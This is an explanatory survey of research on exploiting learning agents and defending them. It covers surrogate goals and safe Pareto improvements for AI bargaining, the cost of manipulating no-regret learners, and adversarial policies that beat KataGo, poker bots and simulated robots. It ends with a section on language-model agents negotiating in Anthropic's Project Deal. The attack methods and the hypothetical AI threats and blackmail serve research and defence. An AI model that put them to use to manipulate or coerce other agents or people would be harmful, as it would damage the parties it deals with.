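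Conitzer and Oesterheld call the choice between equilibria an important and neglected problem. They report experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended up defecting in program games, even though cooperative equilibria existed. Being able to read an opponent's code therefore isn't enough for agents to find a good equilibrium.

### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't agree on what is fair, they might still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, an idea that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. Let p be the programs that the agents would otherwise have used, and let f be a change to those programs. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if

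uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p under consideration

where uᵢ is agent i's payoff. Every agent has to end up at least as well off, however they would have bargained. The most useful changes leave each side's demands as they were and reduce the damage if those demands turn out to be incompatible.

One method is to give an AI a surrogate goal. The designer makes it care about something that doesn't matter, so that others will threaten that instead. Suppose a blackmailer can spend $50,000 to destroy a data centre worth $10 million, and demands $1 million not to. The owner's AI pays 40% of the time, and the blackmailer carries out the threat whenever the AI refuses. On average, the owner loses $6.4 million and the blackmailer gains $370,000.

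Now suppose the owner makes the AI equally averse to someone deleting a worthless file, and just as likely to pay to prevent it. If deleting the file costs the blackmailer only $40,000, it will threaten to do that instead. Its average gain rises to $376,000, while the owner's average loss falls to $400,000. A surrogate goal therefore prevents the damage from threats that fail, but it doesn't protect the owner from exploitation, because the owner pays just as often as before.

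Another method is renegotiation. In the agenda's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could keep its demand but add a proposal that, if the demands conflict, they fight for control without the doomsday device. The proposal would take effect only if both AIs made it. The fight would still do damage, but both would prefer it to B triggering the device.

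Agents may still have reasons to refuse such a change. If conflict becomes less harmful, the other side risks less by demanding more. DiGiovanni described this problem in 2023 for Yudkowsky's series of worsening offers. He imagines an AI called Clippy that expects a more cautious AI, Friendly, to back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to the procedure, Friendly no longer has to fear the worst kind of fight and might demand more, so Clippy may prefer to refuse.

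Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this participation independence. Clippy can rely on this promise only if it can verify what Friendly would have done had Clippy refused. The condition may also be too weak. An AI could meet it by demanding 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the opponent wouldn't. Researchers disagree about whether agents also need protection against this.

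Agents may also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. The agenda cites a partial solution by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024). Under certain assumptions, each agent will choose to take part in a procedure that leaves it no worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If A demands 50% and B demands 80%, A gets at least 20% and B at least 50%, which are the shares Armstrong's proposal would give them.

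The proof assumes that the agents commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. It also assumes that an agent doesn't expect opponents who stay out of the procedure to punish it for taking part. According to the agenda, one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers its fallback too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively.

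The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to assume they will. Surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making other commitments, because an AI that no longer has anything real at stake could make reckless demands. Developers could also rule them out by accident. For instance, requiring human approval for any change to an AI's values is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if it couldn't reach a human.

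## What exploitation and protection cost

Most theorems about manipulating learners show only that a profitable plan exists. They assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs and can work out the plan, but either can take considerable resources. For the optimizer, exploitation here means earning more than the Stackelberg value, and even reaching that value can be difficult. A rule that makes an agent hard to exploit may also stop it from cooperating.

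### Finding out what the learner wants

An optimizer that knows both players' payoffs can calculate its Stackelberg strategy quickly. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli consider an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs and has to find out by experiment how the learner responds to different strategies. The tax authority, for example, would have to try several audit rates to discover that cheating stops paying at 25%. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) points out that the problem is much harder because it is discontinuous. An authority that settles on 24% instead of 26% saves a little on audits, but the taxpayer then cheats every year.

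The learner also takes time to respond. A mean-based learner judges each action by how it has performed over all past rounds, so a new strategy has a visible effect only once it outweighs the optimizer's earlier play. Suppose each test of a new strategy has to last as long as all the earlier rounds combined. If the first test takes 10 rounds, the tenth ends after 5,120 rounds and the twentieth after more than 5 million.

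Brown and colleagues prove that this kind of growth is sometimes unavoidable. They construct games in which the optimizer needs exponentially many rounds in the number of its actions before its average payoff against a particular mean-based learner can get close to its Stackelberg value. The learner in these games can hedge between several of the optimizer's moves by playing safe actions, which give the optimizer a payoff of zero. It stops playing them only when one move makes up most of the optimizer's past play, so the optimizer has to repeat each move in turn, for longer each time.

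Against any learner without swap regret, the number of rounds needed in the same games grows only polynomially with the number of actions. Learners that keep their regret low over every stretch of the series, not just the whole, also reveal their best responses quickly. So a mean-based learner, which can be very easy to manipulate once the optimizer knows its payoffs, can also be the slowest to reveal them. This is poor protection, though, because the proof covers one learning rule in games designed for the purpose, and an optimizer may have other ways to learn the payoffs. For example, a seller knows without experimenting that buyers prefer low prices.

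### What advice changes

*Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), by Handina, Li and colleagues, studies an optimizer with outside help, such as a program that simulates the learner or a forecast of the learner's payoffs. With a good simulator, the optimizer no longer needs exponentially many rounds, because the simulator accepts any history as input and each test can start with a blank record instead of having to outweigh the old one. A polynomial number of rounds, including those played against the simulator, is enough if the simulator's own regret becomes low early on and the strategy it recommends is worth nearly as much as the true Stackelberg strategy. Anyone who can run a copy of a deployed agent has a nearly ideal simulator.

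A forecast is much less useful if the optimizer doesn't know whether it is accurate. When each player has only two actions, the optimizer can check it easily. If a forecast puts the taxpayer's threshold at 25%, the authority can try 23% and 27% and see whether the taxpayer behaves differently. In larger games, Handina and colleagues prove that no method can always come close to the Stackelberg value when the forecast is accurate and also avoid regret when it is wrong. Confirming a forecast can take about as many rounds as finding the Stackelberg strategy without one.

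### Planning the best attack

Even an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs, the learning rule and the length of the series has to choose from an enormous number of possible action sequences. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds a nearly optimal sequence in every game, even against exponential weights. P = NP would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems had fast solutions. If it is false, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, T, will in some games fall short of the best total payoff by at least cT, where c is a positive constant. The shortfall per round therefore doesn't fade as the series gets longer.

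The theorem holds for very slow learners, with a learning rate as low as 1/T^0.99, where T is the length of the series. The number of actions has to grow with T, but it can grow as slowly as any fixed positive power of T. The proof turns a version of the travelling-salesman problem into a game, so finding the best order of play would amount to finding a good route.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the result to many mean-based learners and to optimizers that use mixed strategies. In its games, the optimizer builds up the learner's record for a target action, then profits from it until the record runs down. Some pairs of targets are incompatible because, if the optimizer builds up both, another of the learner's actions overtakes them and the profit stops. The optimizer therefore needs a large set of targets with no incompatible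 pair. Finding one is as hard as drawing up the longest possible guest list on which no two people quarrel. The figures in the proof imply that no efficient planner could guarantee even 30% of the best total in these games.

Good plans are easier to find in zero-sum games, partly because the optimizer has little to win beyond the value of the game. It can best-respond each round to the learner's current probabilities, which always earns at least that value, and the learner's regret limits how much more any plan could earn. In 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a learner using exponential weights, best-responding averages at least 0 per round, and no plan can average more than about 0.042.

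The hardness results don't protect learners in general-sum games, because they compare the optimizer with the best possible plan rather than with its Stackelberg value. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the optimizer could beat its Stackelberg value by a wide margin by switching from Top to Bottom halfway through, a plan it can find without heavy computation. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for structured problems such as auctions and contracts, for games with two actions on each side, and for learners with short memories. The shaping agents M-FOS and ShapeLLM found profitable manipulations by trial and error, which doesn't guarantee that they found the best ones.

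The theorems also concern the hardest games, which the researchers constructed for the proof. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make good plans easier to find. A designer who relied on this hardness for security would be assuming that the agent's real interactions resemble the constructed games.

### What a regret minimiser gives up

Suppose an agent plays a long prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's last move. If the agent always cooperates, it earns 3 points a round, and no other strategy averages more. But its external regret is 2 points a round, because defecting would have earned 5 a round if tit-for-tat's moves had stayed fixed at cooperation. The agent couldn't have earned 5 every round, since tit-for-tat would have started defecting in the second.

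A no-regret rule therefore can't settle on cooperation. Each round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the agent's total regret, because defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. With exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds, the bound on regret is about 0.083 a round, so the agent can cooperate at most 8.3% of the time in expectation and earns at most about 1.25 a round on average. In a longer series its average approaches 1, a third of what it could have earned. Tit-for-tat earns no more than the agent does, so the agent hasn't been exploited, and its loss comes entirely from the protection.

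Learners also give up the advantages of commitment. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without an equilibrium in pure strategies, at least one of two no-swap-regret players would do substantially better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, the best one to commit to when the other player will respond to it. Suppose an audit costs the tax authority $20, and undetected cheating costs it $100. If both sides use no-swap-regret rules, the taxpayer ends up cheating in 20% of years, and the authority loses an average of $20 a year. If the authority instead audits 26% of the time whatever happens, the taxpayer learns not to cheat, and the authority's average loss falls to $5.20 a year. The main exception is zero-sum games, where commitment gains a player nothing.

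### Policy regret

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), Arora, Dekel and Tewari propose a measure that takes the opponent's reactions into account. Policy regret compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing one action from the start, with the opponent responding to that action throughout:

policy regret = (1/n) × [max over a of Σ uᵢ(a, …, a) − Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aᵢ)]

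The payoff uᵢ now depends on everything the agent has done up to round i. In a long series against tit-for-tat, external and policy regret give very different verdicts:

| Agent's play | Average payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternate between cooperating and defecting | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No learning rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent, because a single move can permanently change how some opponents play. Suppose one opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever. From the second round on, another always cooperates if the agent opened by defecting and always defects if it opened by cooperating. Either first move permanently rules out a better outcome against one of these opponents, and the agent can't know in advance which one it faces.

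If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, the agent can protect itself by holding each action for a block of rounds. It gives the average payoff of each block to an ordinary no-regret rule, which treats the block as a single round. Against tit-for-tat, with blocks of 20 rounds, the averages are:

| Agent's action in this block | after a block of cooperation | after a block of defection |
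|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Defect | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Cooperation now has the better record, so the rule learns to cooperate. The blocks must be longer than the opponent's memory, and learning is slower. For an agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions and sees only its own payoffs, Arora, Dekel and Tewari's bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of rounds. Halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for the usual bound on external regret.

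Low policy regret also makes an agent easy to extort. To keep its policy regret low against the extortion strategy with factor 3, the agent has to learn to cooperate fully, which is what the extortioner wants. An agent that minimises external regret would defect, leaving both sides with a payoff of 1.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) show in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that against some opponents, not just tit-for-tat, any play that avoids one kind of regret must incur the other. They also prove that this conflict disappears when both players use "stable" no-regret rules, such as exponential weights, whose behaviour changes little in response to a few recent moves. Such players can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two exponential-weights learners both end up defecting, and neither has policy regret, because each would have come to defect whatever the other did.

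### Staking only the opponent's mistakes

In a zero-sum game there is no cooperation to lose, but a player that always uses its safe strategy misses chances to profit from weak opponents. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, studied how a player can take some of these chances safely, by staking only what the opponent's errors have already given it. One way to do this is to keep an account:

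1. Start with a balance of 0.
2. Each round, choose any strategy whose average payoff, against the worst possible reply, is below the value of the game by no more than the balance.
3. After the round, add the strategy's average payoff against the move the opponent actually made, minus the value of the game.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the player starts with a balance of 0 and may use only the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors. That mixture averages 0 against every opponent, so the balance stays at 0. The player therefore can't safely exploit even an opponent who has played paper a thousand times in a row.

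Suppose the opponent can also run out of time, which costs it a point whatever the player does. A match might then go like this:

| Round | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Equal mixture | Paper | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | Equal mixture | Runs out of time | +1 | 1 |
| 22 | Scissors | Paper | +1 | 2 |
| 23 | Scissors | Paper | +1 | 3 |
| 24 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 2 |

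A single mistake by the opponent lets the player start exploiting the bias towards paper. If the opponent was setting a trap and now plays rock every time, the player loses the remaining two points and returns to the equal mixture, with no overall loss.

The account must record average payoffs rather than actual wins, because wins may be luck. Suppose the player uses the equal mixture once and, if it wins, risks that point by playing scissors in the next round. An opponent who foresees this plays rock. The player is equally likely to win, tie or lose the first round. Since it then loses any point it won but doesn't recover a point it lost, its expected total over the two rounds is −1/3.

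The method also requires the player to know its safe strategy. In no-limit Texas hold'em, programs have only approximations of one. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* adapts the method by replacing the value of the game with the worst result the approximate strategy could suffer. If that strategy could lose up to 0.1 a hand, the player can't guarantee that it will break even, but it can try to exploit its opponent without risking an average loss of more than 0.1 a hand.

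Some players may prefer to accept a fixed risk from the start. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes an approach in which the player assumes that the opponent follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the player. With a suitable probability, the player becomes much less exploitable and loses only a little profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) lists later methods that limit the risk in larger sequential games, where the amount of computation needed for each new response depends on how far the player can simplify the game.

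### When protection is worth its price

An agent can protect its security value while giving up very little. Over a whole series of the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat falls at most 1 point short of that value, because after the first round it cooperates only when the opponent has just cooperated, and the opponent's cooperation earned it at least 3 points. Two tit-for-tat players still earn 3 points each in every round. An agent that refuses to risk even 1 point must always defect, and gives up 2 points a round with a partner who would have cooperated.

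A guarantee against external regret is worth having when the other side's moves don't depend on the agent's own. A small buyer in a large market is in roughly this position, since its purchases hardly affect the price. External regret compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the other side. That comparison is accurate in such cases, and the standard rules take little computation. When a regular partner reacts to the agent's moves, an agent with the same guarantee can lose most of the gains from working together.

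Upgrading to a guarantee against swap regret usually takes little extra computation for a single learner in an ordinary matrix game, though protecting several learners jointly can take far more. The upgrade is clearly worthwhile for a bidder whose losses are the seller's gains, but harder to justify for a worker under the kind of contract where manipulation leaves both sides better off. No guarantee of this kind secures a fair share, and refusing unfair demands means losing some deals.

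The value of protection also depends on how many others use the same agent. Suppose it costs $100,000 to find a plan that extracts an extra $1 from each user of a shopping agent. The plan isn't worth finding if the agent has 1,000 users, but with a million users it would bring in ten times its cost. An owner who considers only their own dealings may therefore underestimate the risk.

An agent would ideally cooperate with reciprocators and protect itself against everyone else, but telling them apart can be hard because tit-for-tat players and extortioners both reward cooperation and punish defection. The agent can learn more by occasionally defecting to see how its partner responds, but if the partner never forgives, a single defection ends cooperation for good.

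## Whether superhuman game players can still be exploited

If skill removes weaknesses, a program that beats every human at a game should be very hard to exploit. Two-player zero-sum games offer the clearest test because being exploited has only one meaning in them, which is losing to an opponent who plays the best response to the program's strategy. Researchers can also estimate how much such an opponent would win. The programs have also faced intense competitive pressure. Most learn by self-play, playing millions of games against copies of themselves and shifting towards the moves that win.

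### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

Self-play corrects a fault only if some copy of the program exploits it. The copies play alike, so a plan that none of them would try never comes up in training, and the program can be bad at countering it without ever losing a training game because of it.

Training can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the last one. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats its predecessor, but all of them are as exploitable as a player can be. One remedy is to train each version against a mixture of all the earlier ones and then use the mixture as the player, which in this game approaches playing each move a third of the time.

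Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, which nobody can exploit. The proof doesn't cover programs for large games, which use neural networks and see only a tiny share of the possible positions. There was still some reason to hope that strong programs would be hard to exploit, because other researchers had argued that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

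### Attacking a frozen program

Researchers can test how exploitable a program is by freezing it and training a new player, the adversary, to beat it. Because the frozen program doesn't change, the adversary faces an ordinary single-player problem in which the program's replies are part of the environment. As with the attackers that Timbers and colleagues trained, the adversary's winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. An adversary that is simply a better player reveals little, so researchers also look at how much computation it needed and whether weak players can beat the adversary.

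Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this method on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, and could see the runner's actions but not inside its network.

The original blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary did so in 86%, without ever standing up or touching the runner. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the games. Hiding the original blocker's position instead raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%. The adversary was therefore winning by influencing the runner through what it saw. Odd behavior alone wasn't enough, since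 a blocker that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

The attack worked less well elsewhere. In a sumo match, where the adversary loses as soon as it falls over, it beat two of the three targets less often than normal opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged robots, possibly because their bodies gave the adversary fewer ways to influence what the target saw.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. This one won by lying where the runner would trip over it, so the retraining had at least removed the stranger fault.

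### The attack on KataGo

The robots were weaker than humans at these tasks, so their faults might have come from lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and search to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

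The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary started by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

The first adversary beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead on points when that happened. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule limiting when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

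Wang and colleagues then attacked KataGo with the new rule in place. The second adversary lured it into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This also worked against KataGo without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

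With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. More search makes it harder to exploit, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the cyclic adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo easily beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so cycles of who beats whom exist even with very strong programs.

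People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other people have used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

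Players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. This counts against the argument that competition removes exploitable behaviour, because years of games against humans and an enormous amount of self-play had not removed a fault that an amateur could avoid.

Further training also seems to have replaced some of KataGo's weaknesses with others. An adversary that beat an early version did poorly against later ones, and the adversary that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one.

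### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence after more than twice as much training, along with two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat that adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the fault came from the type of network that most Go programs use. They trained new adversaries against each:

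| Defence | New attack | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
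| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This was a new kind of fault, and the adversary needed only 6% of KataGo's computation to find it. The other attacks were variants of the old one, with rings or inner groups of a different shape. The differences are slight to a human, and novices can easily learn to defend against all of these variants. The programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

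The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that beat the nine-round version at 512 visits used less than 5% of that version's computation. But it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and further training stopped helping. The original cyclic adversary, by contrast, had quickly become effective against higher levels of search. Wang and colleagues think that much more such training might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical, and the later results don't rule this out.

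In the nine rounds, finding attacks by training adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Methods that find faults with less computation would therefore help defenders who want to cover many attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one method, MADRID, that searches directly for situations a program handles badly, without training an adversary.

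The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that trains only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails badly for rings. They suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents or directly target an equilibrium.

### Poker and its guarantees

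Poker programs have long used methods that aim for an equilibrium. In counterfactual regret minimisation, two copies of a program play each other, and each runs a no-regret rule at every decision point. The program then plays its average strategy over all of training. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitabilities of the two average strategies together are at most the sum of the two copies' regrets. If each copy's regret is 0.01 a hand, no opponent can gain more than 0.02 a hand over the value of the game.

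In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016), Lisý and Bowling report that by 2015 this approach had produced Cepheus, a program that essentially solved limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. Cepheus needed more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. No-limit hold'em is far too large to solve this way, so programs for it solved a smaller version that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes, and the guarantee applies only to that version.

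Lisý and Bowling measured what this simplification cost with a test called local best response:

1. Start by treating every hand the target might hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the target's actions, use its known strategy and Bayes' rule to update these probabilities.
3. For each possible action, calculate the average result if neither side bets again.
4. Take the best action, and repeat at the next decision.

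For example, suppose the pot is $100 and the tester has a 40% chance of holding the better hand. Checking is worth $40. If the tester bets $100, the target folds half of its possible hands, and the tester beats 30% of the rest. The bet is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100), or $45, so the tester bets.

Even this short-sighted opponent beat strong poker programs by a wide margin. Three leading programs had finished the 2016 computer poker competition within 0.02 big blinds a hand of one another, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with two older programs. All four lost more than 3 big blinds a hand, which is more than four times the 0.75 a player loses by folding every hand.

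Tournament results also predicted exploitability poorly. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four in this test, but it had lost to Slumbot in the competition. Most of the target's losses came from how it grouped hands, because it sometimes treated quite different hands as the same.

### Newer programs

Researchers have since found ways to aim for an equilibrium in large games without solving a smaller version first. One is to penalise a program for moving too far from a reference strategy, and to update that reference from time to time. The penalty damps the cycles that ordinary self-play can produce. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) apply such a method to poker in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*. Their program, which trained for four days, does not group hands together and chooses freely among bet sizes. Across 900,000 hands, it played about as well as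 an improved Slumbot.

The local best response lost about 1.6 big blinds a hand to this program, a large change from 2016. But the test can miss weaknesses. One program that Lisý and Bowling tested did not group hands but had trained with very few bet sizes. When the local best response used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand, although a true best response would have won 0.09. When it used other sizes, it won 2.4. Kubíček and colleagues' program trains with many bet sizes, so it should be less vulnerable to that particular attack.

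Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the types of each other's pieces, has far more hidden information than poker. DeepNash, the program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), used similar methods and reached the top three on an online platform. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player.

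Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for a weakness, and was paid for every win. These conditions make the match stronger evidence than an ordinary one, but 20 games are far fewer than an adversary plays in training, and KataGo would also have passed such a test. Sokota and colleagues report that reducing the penalty too quickly in training made the program less random and often easy to exploit, so the result depends on reducing it at the right pace.

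Plain self-play also produced good results against people. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe a program for a strategy game with hidden information. It ranked first on a public ladder in every week of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Two months of public play would probably expose a fault that people can easily find, but the weakness behind the KataGo attack went unnoticed for longer.

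Researchers have trained adversaries against recent programs, with mixed results. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested four agents for competitive Pokémon, the strongest of which had won matches against a player good enough to qualify for the world championships. Adversaries trained for 3 million steps beat all four almost every time. In Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that adversaries earned less against later versions of a program than against earlier ones, but still made about 0.25 units a round. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an agent that had trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all of the agents that had trained against opponents.

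More training therefore often makes a program harder to exploit, especially when the training includes varied opponents or aims at an equilibrium. Strength against ordinary opponents is a much less reliable sign that a program is hard to exploit. In games too large to solve, the best available evidence is still how well the program resists the attacks researchers have tried.

### What an adaptive program would change

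Those who think capable agents avoid exploitation can reply that all these targets were frozen, so they could not learn from their losses. KataGo played its thousandth game against the cyclic adversary the same way it played its first, whereas a human who lost three games in the same odd way would try something else.

Freezing is a realistic assumption for many systems. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. Still, the owner of a frozen program could replace it after repeated losses, and a more capable program might learn from its own losses.

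A program could easily notice over several games that it was being exploited. If it normally loses one game in 100, it has a one-in-a-million chance of losing three in a row by bad luck, whereas an adversary that wins 90% of the time will win three in a row 73% of the time. Exploitation is much harder to notice within a single game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

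Once a program detects that it is being exploited, it could switch to another strategy. For example, an owner with three Go programs could use a no-regret rule to choose one for each game, and in the long run would do at least nearly as well as if they had always used the best of the three. This helps only if at least one of the programs resists the attack, but the cyclic attack works on many Go programs because they were all trained in similar ways.

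The program could also retrain. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against one fixed attack costs little compared with finding it, and they suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. If a new attack costs $18,000 to find and $1,000 to fix, the attacker has to win more than $18,000 before the fix arrives to make a profit. But retraining can make a program worse against other opponents. When Gleave and colleagues trained their runner only against the adversary, it could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Mixing in normal opponents mostly prevented this.

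Some evidence suggests that one agent can adapt and still be hard to exploit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that learned to profit from opponents with obvious flaws and held up against equilibrium play. The agent played two miniature versions of poker, and neither kind of opponent had trained to manipulate its learning. An attacker who knew how the agent adapts could try to do that, as the shaping agents did in the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary retraining has no no-regret guarantee.

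Adaptation also comes too late when a single loss is very damaging. An attacker with a copy of the program can practise in private, where the owner sees no losses, and first use the finished attack in the match that matters most.

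## How language-model agents fare against other agents

When researchers had agents built on language models bargain with one another, some models got much better prices than others, and some occasionally accepted deals that were worse than no deal at all. A bad deal can be harder to recognize than a loss at Go or poker, which have fixed rules and a clear loser. An agent buying a second-hand bicycle for its owner has to guess what the seller would accept and what the owner is willing to pay, and the owner may never learn whether a better deal was possible.

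Getting a poor bargain is a different failure from accepting a loss. Suppose a seller would rather keep an item than sell it for less than $100, and a buyer would pay at most $200. Any price in between benefits both and divides a $100 surplus between them. A seller who accepts $110 still gains from the sale and has at worst accepted an unfair share of the surplus. A seller who accepts $90 has fallen below its security value, because it could have done better by walking away.

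### A marketplace run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small marketplace that the company, which develops the Claude models, opened for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to behave. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

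Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its most advanced models at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. They learned which market was real only after answering a survey.

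Because the same people offered the same things in every market, Anthropic could estimate what difference the model made. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made none:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
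| Selling price of 44 items sold by both models | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so Haiku's clients lost roughly an eighth of the price on a typical trade, whether they were buying or selling. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports a much smaller gap in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both agents had been equally capable. Used goods have no standard price, which leaves more to bargain over and might explain the difference.

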